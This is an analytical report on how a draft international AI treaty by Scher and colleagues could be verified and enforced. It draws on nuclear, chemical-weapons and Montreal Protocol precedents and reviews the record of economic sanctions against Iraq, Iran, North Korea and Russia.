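The draft by Scher and colleagues bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, make its training cheaper, or improve AI chips. It leaves research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, unrestricted. An international body would define which research is restricted and revise the definition when necessary.

Such a ban has some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have led to a Supreme Court ruling. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

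Inspectors would track where researchers work, interview them, and place auditors in organisations whose work is close to what is banned. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If an interviewer can conduct 400 interviews a year, 25 interviewers could see each of the 5,000 staff twice a year, and 350 could do the same for all 70,000 conference attendees. The cost would be modest, but an interview might reveal little, because a researcher can think about a banned subject at home and deny it.

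The research ban is easier to verify where researchers need chips for their experiments. Under the draft, training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in such a run would be evidence of banned research. Smaller experiments would escape this check, and so might a few people working on an entirely different approach with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies are much more likely to notice large efforts than small ones.

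### Inspecting without learning secrets

Inspectors who re-run a company's training need its data, settings and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Governments would also worry about exposing military data or giving a rival a copy of a powerful model. Arms control inspections involved the same trade-off between transparency and security.

For AI, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues would have the inspectors supply and guard the chips to prevent the developer from falsifying the results, while the developer controls everything that leaves the building so that the inspectors cannot take its secrets. The developer brings in its code, data and weights, the cluster repeats the selected segments, and only the verdict goes out. Each pass-or-fail verdict is one bit, so a thousand of them would fill 125 bytes, far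 too little to smuggle out a model.

The two sides would still have to trust the chips. A re-run is most accurate on the kind of chip the developer used, but the developer's country may have made that chip and hidden a function in it. Inspectors could instead convert the code for their own hardware or imitate the foreign chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitation would multiply the cost about 10,000 times, so inspectors could use it for only a tiny part of a training run.

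Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to open to inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows more automatic monitoring there and fewer visits by foreigners. This might persuade governments to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would know to do it in those data centres.

### Switching off what nobody can verify

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch off their chips if the available methods cannot show that the chips are doing only permitted work. Inspectors then watch the chips continuously to make sure they stay off. A power meter and a camera are enough for this, and neither reveals code or data. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point.

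The fallback would allow a treaty to start before the better methods are ready, but it would be expensive. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At that price, switching off a tenth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would leave roughly $60 billion of hardware idle, or somewhat less if newer chips provide the same computing power more cheaply. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, so owners who waited two years for a new verification method could lose much of their investment. Businesses and the public would lose the services that ran on the chips. The United States, which has most of the known large data centres, would probably bear the largest share of these losses. Permitted use of chips is also one of the draft's incentives for states to join, and switching chips off weakens that incentive.

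This cost would pressure the treaty's technical body to accept a doubtful method. Negotiators could reduce the pressure by agreeing beforehand on the required detection rate and having experts try to defeat each method.

A switched-off data centre also remains intact. If a government expelled the inspectors and restored the power, 100,000 chips could still exceed the draft's limit that same day. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and dismantling the factories instead. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided to keep the chips for their permitted uses and rely on monitoring and the other members' willingness to act.

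## Who decides that a state has broken the rules

Once inspectors have evidence of a violation, a group of other governments usually decides whether the state has broken the rules. Those governments have alliances and trade to consider as well as the evidence. They took three years to find Iran non-compliant, and the first penalty came more than a year later.

### Iran, 2002 to 2006

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a suspected violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can find a state non-compliant by majority vote, and no member has a veto. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can go to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, even without proof that the accused state is building a bomb. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions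 that bind every state, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

The Iranian case began on 14 August 2002, when an exiled opposition group held a press conference in Washington and described two "top secret" nuclear facilities under construction at Natanz and Arak (Gerami and Goldschmidt, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, 2012). Inspectors visited in February 2003 and later found traces of highly enriched uranium. In September the American ambassador told the Board that the known facts justified an immediate finding of non-compliance, but agreed to give Iran a last chance (Scoop, *U.S. Urges IAEA resolution on Iran's nuke program*, 2003).

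Britain, France and Germany then negotiated directly with Iran, which promised on 21 October 2003 to suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections. Less than three weeks later, the agency's director general sent the Board a detailed list of Iran's breaches. The United States again pressed for a formal finding of non-compliance. According to Persbo (2003), the three European governments opposed the finding to protect their agreement, while Iran hinted that it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board settled on a text that criticised Iran without making the finding. PBS (2003) reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the text proof of innocence, while the American ambassador said it acknowledged non-compliance.

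The Board changed its position after Iran resumed uranium conversion, a step before enrichment, in August 2005. On 24 September it found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with Russia and China among the 12 states that abstained. But it based the finding (IAEA, 2005) on breaches already reported in November 2003. It also did not vote to report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, after Iran had restarted enrichment work.

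| Date | Step | Days since the press conference |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2002 | Opposition group reveals the sites | 0 |
| 10 November 2003 | Director general details the breaches | 453 |
| 24 September 2005 | Board finds non-compliance | 1,137 |
| 4 February 2006 | Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 1,270 |
| 23 December 2006 | Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 1,592 |

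The whole process took four years and four months, long enough for about 45 training runs of five weeks each. Gathering evidence took little more than a quarter of that time. The longest gap, 684 days, was between the report and the finding that relied on it. Governments spent those days bargaining with Iran, using the threat of a finding as leverage. In return for the delay, Iran suspended part of its programme and gave inspectors more access. A similar bargain over AI would make sense only if the accused state stopped training while it negotiated.

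The Board has not treated every case alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, asks in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* why neither South Korea nor Egypt, which had also failed to declare nuclear work, was reported to the Security Council. There were reasons for leniency towards South Korea, since its experiments were much smaller than Iran's programme and its government cooperated. But without a written rule on such differences, an accused state can say that the judges are more lenient with their friends. Iran's foreign ministry made a similar complaint in 2005, when it blamed the vote on pressure by certain powers.

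### When each side judges the other

The INF Treaty had a commission in which the American and Russian governments could discuss complaints, but no board that could settle them. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty with a cruise missile, it withheld much of its evidence to protect its sources, and it did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too.

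In January 2019 Russia displayed the launch container of its 9M729 missile and said the missile could fly 480 km, just under the 500 km at which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty's ban began. American officials refused to attend, because looking at a stationary container cannot show how far a missile can fly. NATO's members had already accepted the American accusation that the missile broke the treaty, but Russia had no reason to treat them as neutral. The United States then left the treaty, which also freed Russia from the ban. In 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

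### Finding another judge for Syria

In Syria, OPCW inspectors could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but their mandate did not let them say who. In 2015 the Security Council therefore set up a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others.

Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate in October and November 2017, and the investigation closed. The OPCW's members then held a special conference in June 2018, where Russia had no veto. They voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify attackers, exceeding the two-thirds of votes cast that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. In April 2020 a new OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017.

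This took three years, and the team could not punish anyone. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organization, but Russia could still veto sanctions in the Security Council. Even so, the OPCW had put an official finding on record against the wishes of Russia, a permanent member of the council.

### The Montreal Protocol's committee

Most breaches of the Montreal Protocol are missed targets or late reports, and its procedure suits them. A committee of ten member states from different regions hears the cases. Another member, the treaty's secretariat or the state having trouble complying can raise a case. The committee looks for a way to bring the state back into compliance and makes recommendations to the full meeting of members, which can offer help, issue a warning or suspend treaty privileges. The state under discussion can explain itself but cannot help write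 or adopt the recommendations.

In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals by the January 1996 deadline. The committee worked out a schedule with Russia, foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and the members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals in the meantime. Russia objected to the restrictions but ended production in 2000. The five-year delay was tolerable because each extra tonne did little damage and Russia had not hidden the problem.

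Under an AI treaty, a similar committee could handle cases of registration errors and staff shortages. An illegal training run by a company would be harder to handle, because the committee would need evidence showing whether the government had reported the company or protected it.

### When the United States or China is the accused

The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to avoid delays like those over Iran. Any member can accuse another. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the draft's Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. If the Council acted immediately, inspectors could enter a suspected warehouse six days after the complaint.

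Under the draft, the accuser would also have less to prove, because unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. A government could not defend itself by claiming that an oversized model was for weather forecasting. The Council would need to establish only the size of the run and who was responsible for it, so there would be no dispute over intentions like the one over Iran's.

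But the Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and both must agree before it can act. The draft does not require an accused member to step aside. If American intelligence found signs of a secret training run in a Chinese military data centre, China could veto the inspection, then the finding, and then any penalty. The United States could do the same if it were accused, and either could protect an ally. The treaty's technical body can order chips switched off when it cannot verify their use, but either Council member can veto that decision too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator", but it can be neutral only when neither member has a stake in the case.

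If the Council is deadlocked, any member with "credible evidence" can still act alone. The member should try measures such as sanctions first, but the draft allows sabotage or a military strike as a last resort. The Council reviews such actions afterwards, but the United States or China could again veto a ruling that its own strike was unjustified. The two powers would each be acting on their own verdict, as the INF parties did, but with more dangerous options than leaving the treaty.

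Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this. They expect both powers to insist on judging the evidence themselves, and their draft requires the technical body to give both everything it collects. The two powers would then have less room to dispute the facts than the INF parties had. No voting rule can force a superpower to accept a verdict, but a finding would still matter to the other members, who would have to decide whether to join in sanctions. The draft does not give those members the technical body's full data. It also has no assembly that can overrule or bypass the Council, so they could not repeat what the OPCW's members did over Syria.

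Requiring the accused state to step aside, as under the Montreal Protocol, would not be enough, because in a council of two the accuser would be the only judge left. The Council would need more members, or the treaty could let an independent panel establish the facts and leave governments to choose the penalty.

Negotiators could also change what happens when the Council disagrees. Under the draft, training runs in the monitored range need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so disagreement stops the run. Disagreement also stops a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it. If the AI draft followed the same principle, an inspection would go ahead unless both the United States and China objected. Each would then face more inspections it did not want, though the draft's limit of 20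 a year in any one country would help contain the number.

### Automatic triggers

Another way to limit vetoes is to choose the penalties before anyone breaks the rules. One proposal for an agreement among middle powers (states with economic or technical weight other than the United States and China) would define red lines for AI research and specify a response to each. When a state crossed a line, all members would respond together, so that no member could quietly leave the others to bear the burden of retaliation.

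The Security Council has used a trigger of this kind. Its resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback" clause. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the lifted sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions a month later despite objections from Russia and China.

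An automatic trigger removes the vote on penalties, but someone still has to decide whether the state broke the rules. The IAEA's statute already contains a trigger. It requires that the Board "shall report the non-compliance" to the Security Council, which leaves the Board no choice, according to New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*. In Iran's case, the Board avoided reporting for almost two years by not making a finding of non-compliance, and then postponed the report for another four months. If a finding automatically brought a severe penalty under an AI agreement, members might be equally reluctant to make one.

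### Statistical and secret evidence

Automatic penalties are also dangerous when the evidence is a statistical test. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 data centres, two of which are breaking the rules. A test of their power use catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. Inspectors then give the sites that failed a second and a third test, equally accurate and independent of the first.

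| Tests failed | Violators flagged | Honest sites flagged | Violators as a share of flagged sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 50 | 3 per cent |
| Two | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39 per cent |
| Three | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92 per cent |

If one failed test triggered sanctions, nearly all of them would fall on honest operators. Waiting for three failed tests makes an accusation reliable, but it takes longer and lowers the chance of catching a violator from 90 to 73 per cent. A treaty could call for an inspection after one failed test, sealed chips after two, and a formal accusation after three. The figures are worse if the tests share a weakness, such as when an unusual but legal workload makes all of them give wrong results.

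Intelligence agencies usually forbid recipients of their information to pass it on, so the Council might have evidence it could not show to the accused state or to the other members. Secret evidence can also be wrong. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim relied heavily on a defector who later admitted that he had lied.

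One solution is to use intelligence to choose where to inspect, and to treat a refusal to allow inspection as a violation in itself. The IAEA did this in North Korea. In February 1993, after American satellite images suggested that the country was hiding nuclear waste, the agency asked to inspect two sites. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance without having to prove what the sites contained. The Security Council then only urged North Korea to cooperate, and imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until the country tested a bomb in 2006.

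## What economic sanctions on states have achieved

The Security Council has kept North Korea under sanctions since the country's first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea has tested five more bombs. In 1976, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a plutonium separation plant after the United States threatened to withhold loans and reconsider the alliance. A fair judgement of sanctions has to count both results, though successful threats are usually less well documented than failed embargoes.

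### How governments raise the pressure

The mildest sanctions apply to named people, companies and goods. Governments freeze the foreign bank accounts of the officials responsible, refuse them visas, and ban sales of equipment that the target needs for the disputed activity. Financial sanctions affect far more people. If foreign banks stop dealing with the target's banks, its importers struggle to pay even for goods that are still legal. Energy sanctions cut the income of a government that depends on oil or gas exports. A wide embargo bans almost all trade, usually with exceptions for food and medicine.

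These measures bind only people and firms under the sanctioning governments' jurisdiction. Secondary sanctions penalize firms in third countries that trade with the target. A Chinese refinery that buys Iranian oil breaks no Chinese law, but the United States can shut the refinery and its bank out of the American financial system. Few large banks will take that risk, because so much trade is in dollars. In 2014 they saw how large American penalties could be, when the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Secondary sanctions can apply even to payments that never pass through the United States.

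### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed, covers 204 episodes between 1914 and 2000. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. An episode in which the government got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions made only a minor contribution (2) scores 8 and counts as a failure. By this standard, 70 episodes (34 per cent) succeeded at least partly.

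| What the sanctions were for | Episodes | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Modest changes, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51 per cent |
| Changing the regime | 80 | 31 per cent |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21 per cent |
| Weakening a state's military potential | 29 | 31 per cent |
| Other major changes of policy | 33 | 30 per cent |

In a later essay, *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer again reports success in a third of episodes, this time out of 224, and calls the standards for success "tolerant".

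Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, considers the criteria for success far too loose. He reviewed the 40 reported successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the dataset and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. Of the other 35, he argues that 18 were settled by direct or indirect force. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and three were unclear.

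Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers ask different questions. Pape asks whether sanctions can change a government's political behaviour without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions made a real contribution alongside other pressure. Pape's count is more relevant to a treaty whose members would be unwilling to attack a violator, for example because it had nuclear weapons. Even Hufbauer and colleagues, whose count is higher, found success in only 19 per cent of episodes where relations had been hostile beforehand. There were nine such successes, and seven of the nine involved military force or the threat of it.

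Sanctions have a better record when threats are counted too. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. The target gave in at least partly in 27 per cent of all cases, or 37.5 per cent of those with a known outcome. Including negotiated settlements raises these figures to 41 and 56 per cent. However, nearly half the cases are trade disputes, in which a government may have to give up only a tariff.

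Hufbauer and colleagues also advise against raising the pressure slowly, which is an argument against graduated sanctions. The successful episodes they studied lasted 4.4 years on average, and the failures 8.4. Given time, a target finds other suppliers and rallies its public against the countries imposing the sanctions. In 1988 the United States imposed sanctions on Panama in small steps, then weakened them with exemptions, and eventually had to use troops to remove Manuel Noriega. The averages exaggerate the effect of delay, since sanctions normally end when they succeed and can continue for years when they fail. The cost to the target may be better evidence. Excluding Iraq, it averaged 3.3 per cent of national income in successes and 1.6 per cent in failures.

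This is an argument against raising the pressure over time in a single dispute, but a treaty could still match the penalty to how serious the violation is.

### Threats that never have to be carried out

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) explains why sanctions look less effective than they are when we count only those that were imposed, which leaves out the threats that worked. When one government threatens to cut off trade unless another changes its policy, the target can give in or stand firm. If it stands firm, the first government must back down or carry out the threat. Sanctions cost both governments money, so a target that would eventually give in does better to do so at once. A government that would never carry out its threat does better not to make it. If both governments knew each other's intentions and could divide the disputed issue as they liked, every threat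 would succeed and no government would ever impose sanctions.

Governments bluff and misjudge each other. They also fear that conceding now will weaken them in the next dispute, so a sanctioning state's adversaries resist more than its allies do. Sanctions therefore fall mostly on states that had already decided to resist.

Suppose 100 governments are tempted to break a rule and the prospect of sanctions stops 80 of them. The other 20 break it, and sanctions later persuade four of them to stop. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20 per cent, although the policy worked on 84 of the 100 governments.

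Cases in which a government gives in to a threat of sanctions are hard to find in security disputes, because the government prefers to keep its concession quiet. Drezner therefore used 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where the law requires officials to make threats openly. The United States imposed sanctions in 60 of these disputes and won significant concessions in 41.7 per cent of them. It only threatened sanctions in the other 135 and won concessions in 66.7 per cent. The gap is smaller in the broader data from Morgan and colleagues, where 262 of the 567 cases involving only threats (46 per cent) ended in a concession or settlement, compared with 314 of the 845 cases in which sanctions followed (37 per cent).

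Sanctions over nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to sanctions over AI limits. In 1976 the United States began passing laws to cut off aid to states that sought the means to make nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this deterred states that depended on the United States for trade or protection. He argues that only isolated regimes with little to lose still started weapons programmes, so the sanctions then imposed on them usually failed. His evidence includes statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started a weapons programme between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

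Other changes in the same years might explain part of the decline. Reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, object that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Exporters began to restrict sales of nuclear technology through the group in the 1970s. American allies, whose dependence on the United States made them vulnerable to sanctions, also had less need of a bomb while American forces protected them. Even so, South Korea and Taiwan, which both faced dangerous neighbours, had started work on nuclear weapons and stopped under American pressure.

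A threat of sanctions also deters only governments that expect to be caught. In a policy brief, Harvard's Belfer Center notes that American intelligence detected nuclear weapons programmes sooner in countries that had a nuclear energy programme, and that these countries were more likely to face sanctions.

### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The Security Council started with the most severe step when it banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to Pape, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress in December 1990 that the embargo would probably force Saddam Hussein out of Kuwait but might take one to two years. An American-led coalition drove his army out after seven months, so nobody knows whether Hufbauer and Schott were right.

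After the war the Council kept the embargo, now to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors confirm that it had done so. Iraq destroyed most of these weapons within a few years, partly in secret, and had suspended its programmes by 1996, as Coe and Vaynman note. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Saddam's main aim had been to escape the sanctions. By that account the embargo contributed to disarmament, though inspectors and air strikes did too.

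Iraq gained little by complying, because the United States also wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power. In 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States would not agree to lift the sanctions in return for disarmament alone. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for four years. Iraq earned about $11 billion by smuggling oil, and Hufbauer and colleagues describe the coalition as badly divided by 1999. The Security Council ended the embargo in May 2003, after the invasion had removed Saddam.

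### Iran, 2006 to 2026

In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. In December the Council imposed its first sanctions, which banned sales of nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of listed people and firms. Three more rounds by 2010 added travel bans, limits on banks, and an embargo on heavy weapons. During these years Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to many thousands.

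The economic pressure became severe only when the United States and Europe went beyond the UN measures. From 2010, US law threatened foreign banks that dealt with listed Iranian banks, and later those that handled payments for Iranian oil. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the main international network for messages between banks, cut off Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013, less than a year and a half after the European embargo took effect, and a full deal in July 2015. Under the full deal, it shipped out almost all its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent.

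Sanctions were only part of the reason Iran accepted a deal under which it gave up much of its nuclear programme and kept the rest. Iranians had also elected a president who promised to negotiate, and the United States had dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. It restored its own sanctions and demanded much more, including an end to enrichment and to support for armed groups abroad. European governments opposed this, and the European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions. Large firms left Iran anyway to keep their access to the American market, and Iran's oil exports fell even lower than they had before 2015. Hufbauer and colleagues had written in 2007 that threatening allies' firms to gain their cooperation was costly and had never been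 effective. The threat worked on the firms in 2018, but the sanctions did not make Iran accept the American demands. From July 2019 Iran broke the deal's limits one after another, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent. Chinese refineries later bought most of its oil, through small companies with little business in the United States.

The UN sanctions could still return through the snapback clause. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but 13 of the 15 Council members rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, used it in August 2025. The sanctions legally returned after a Russian and Chinese draft to delay them won only four votes. But Russia and China declared the restored sanctions invalid, and China was the most important buyer. The sanctions also did not bring inspectors back to the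 bombed sites, and a second war began in February 2026.

### North Korea since 2006

The Council has demanded more of North Korea than in the other three cases, since it wants the country to abandon every nuclear weapon and the programme behind them. It increased the penalties after each test. In 2006 it banned trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. It added financial limits in 2013 and restricted mineral exports in 2016. It banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, only in 2017, 11 years after the first test.

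Under this last round, North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the country's main nuclear complex if the United States agreed to lift most of the sanctions imposed since 2016. President Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its bombs and other facilities. By then the country had tested a bomb much more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, and missiles that could probably reach the United States. If the Council had imposed the same restrictions in 2006, North Korea would have had a much smaller weapons programme to give up.

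From 2009 a panel of UN experts reported on North Korea's smuggling, often naming the ships and companies involved. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, when it was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained in force because lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. That October, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. It can publish the same kind of evidence, but Russia and China do not accept its authority.

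### Russia since 2022

Russia had the world's eleventh-largest economy when it invaded Ukraine. The coalition against it had an economy roughly 30 times as large as Russia's, compared with a median ratio of about 105 in the episodes studied by Hufbauer and colleagues.

The threat of sanctions did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. President Biden warned Vladimir Putin of severe economic measures in December 2021, more than two months before the invasion. Putin had some reason to doubt the warning, because Western governments had imposed limited sanctions after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Germany had later supported a new pipeline for Russian gas.

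The response in 2022 was much harsher. Within days the coalition froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several large banks off from SWIFT. It also banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia. The European ban on seaborne Russian crude began only in December 2022, together with a rule that Western firms could ship or insure Russian oil for other buyers only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. At the end of 2023 the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry, and in October 2025 it sanctioned the two largest Russian oil companies.

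In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by less than 2 per cent, then grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth slowed to around 1 per cent in 2025. China and India bought the oil that Europe had stopped buying, usually at a discount. Sanctions made the war more expensive and Russian weapons harder to build, but Russia was still fighting at the end of 2025, almost four years after the invasion.

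### What holds a coalition together

Several governments can cut off more of a target's trade than one can. Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions by several states succeeded in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for sanctions by a single state. Hufbauer and colleagues found no such difference overall, possibly because governments seek allies mainly when the demand is ambitious. They did find more cooperation in successful cases than in failed ones among attempts to weaken a state's military or force another major change.

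The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that other states join sanctions when the leading state visibly bears high costs, because this shows it will not soon give up. An international organization helps by tying sanctions to members' other interests. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Community banned Argentine imports. Several members had doubts about renewing the ban, but they were also negotiating with Britain over the Community's budget and farm prices, so both sides had something to trade.

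In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), Drezner concluded that sanctions coalitions fail mainly after the agreement is made, when individual members go back to trading with the target. Coalitions hold up better when an international organization supports them. Payments to members can also help, as in 1990 and 1991, when the Gulf states and Western governments compensated Egypt and Turkey for much of what they lost by supporting the pressure on Iraq.

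Every extra member also has its own interests to protect. EU sanctions need every member state's consent, and those on Russia's economy expire unless members renew them every six months. Hungary obtained an exemption for the oil it receives by pipeline. A powerful state outside the coalition can do more damage than a reluctant member. Sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, and under six when none did, according to Hufbauer and colleagues. They add that long sanctions may partly explain the help, because they give a rival power time to step in.

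### Whether the target believes in relief

A government will give in to sanctions only if it believes that they will then end. The American research institute CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has become unable to offer meaningful relief to states that give up nuclear weapons programmes. One of its examples is Iraq, which disarmed, stayed under sanctions and was invaded. Another is the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea, which froze the country's plutonium production for eight years in return for promises of fuel, reactors and better relations. CNAS says that North Korea violated the spirit of the agreement with a secret enrichment programme, but only after the United States had failed to keep its commitments.

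Libya is the best example of sanctions relief that worked. The Security Council suspended its sanctions in 1999 as soon as Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi also gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year. The American invasion of Iraq probably also influenced his decision. But in 2011 Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

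American law makes promises of lasting sanctions relief hard to keep. A president can suspend many sanctions but cannot stop a successor from restoring them. During talks in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave a new deal, and the Biden administration could not give one. A snapback clause, which lets governments restore sanctions quickly, gives the target less security but makes those governments more willing to lift sanctions.

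### The harm to civilians

Sanctions strong enough to change a government's mind usually hurt people who have no influence over it. Pape notes that even an unpopular government can often protect its supporters and shift the hardship onto opponents. Iraqis lived on government rations through the 1990s, which gave Saddam more control over them. The UN allowed Iraq to sell oil for food and medicine, but the first supplies arrived only in 1997. Two heads of the UN's humanitarian operation there later resigned in protest at the sanctions.

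The most famous estimate of child deaths in Iraq under sanctions is wrong, however. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government suggested that 500,000 more young children had died than would have if earlier trends had continued. Later surveys found no such rise in child deaths, and in 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli of the London School of Economics concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the data. Iraq's poverty was real, but there is no reliable count of the deaths.

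Governments have responded by aiming sanctions at leaders and particular industries, but these targeted sanctions tend to be less effective. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the success rate at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 per cent for most targeted ones. Exemptions for medicine also do not always protect supplies. Iranian hospitals ran short of some drugs after 2012 and again after 2018, partly because foreign banks refused to handle even permitted payments.

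### Which targets gave way

| Target | Demand | Outside support | Prospect of relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | Stop seeking the means to build a bomb | None that could replace the United States | American loans and protection would continue | Both stopped |
| Libya, 1992–2003 | Hand over suspects, later weapons programmes | Little | Sanctions suspended after the first concession | Complied |
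| Iran, 2012–2015 | Limit enrichment | Buyers in Asia cut their purchases | Most nuclear-related sanctions would end | Accepted limits |
| Iran since 2018 | End enrichment and much else | China bought most of its oil | Doubtful after the American exit | Enriched more |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Disarm and prove it | Smuggling through neighbours | Poor while Saddam ruled | Disarmed, but obstructed inspectors |
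| North Korea since 2006 | Give up all nuclear weapons | China, later also Russia | Distant | Kept its weapons |
| Russia since 2022 | End the war | China and India | Uncertain | Still fighting at the end of 2025 |

The two Iranian cases are the most informative, because the country, the dispute and the economic damage were similar in both. In 2015 Iran's leaders could accept the demand and stay in power, and they expected to benefit from doing so. After 2018 the demands were much broader, and the United States had just broken the previous agreement. Iraq and North Korea had even less reason to expect that compliance would make them safe.

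Sanctions have also succeeded more often against friendly states. Hufbauer and colleagues found a success rate of 46 per cent against them, more than twice the rate against hostile states, and 47 per cent against democracies compared with 28 per cent against autocracies. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* gives the example of the 1956 Suez crisis, when American financial pressure worked on Britain and France. An ally has more trade and protection to lose, and does not expect its friend to exploit a concession later.

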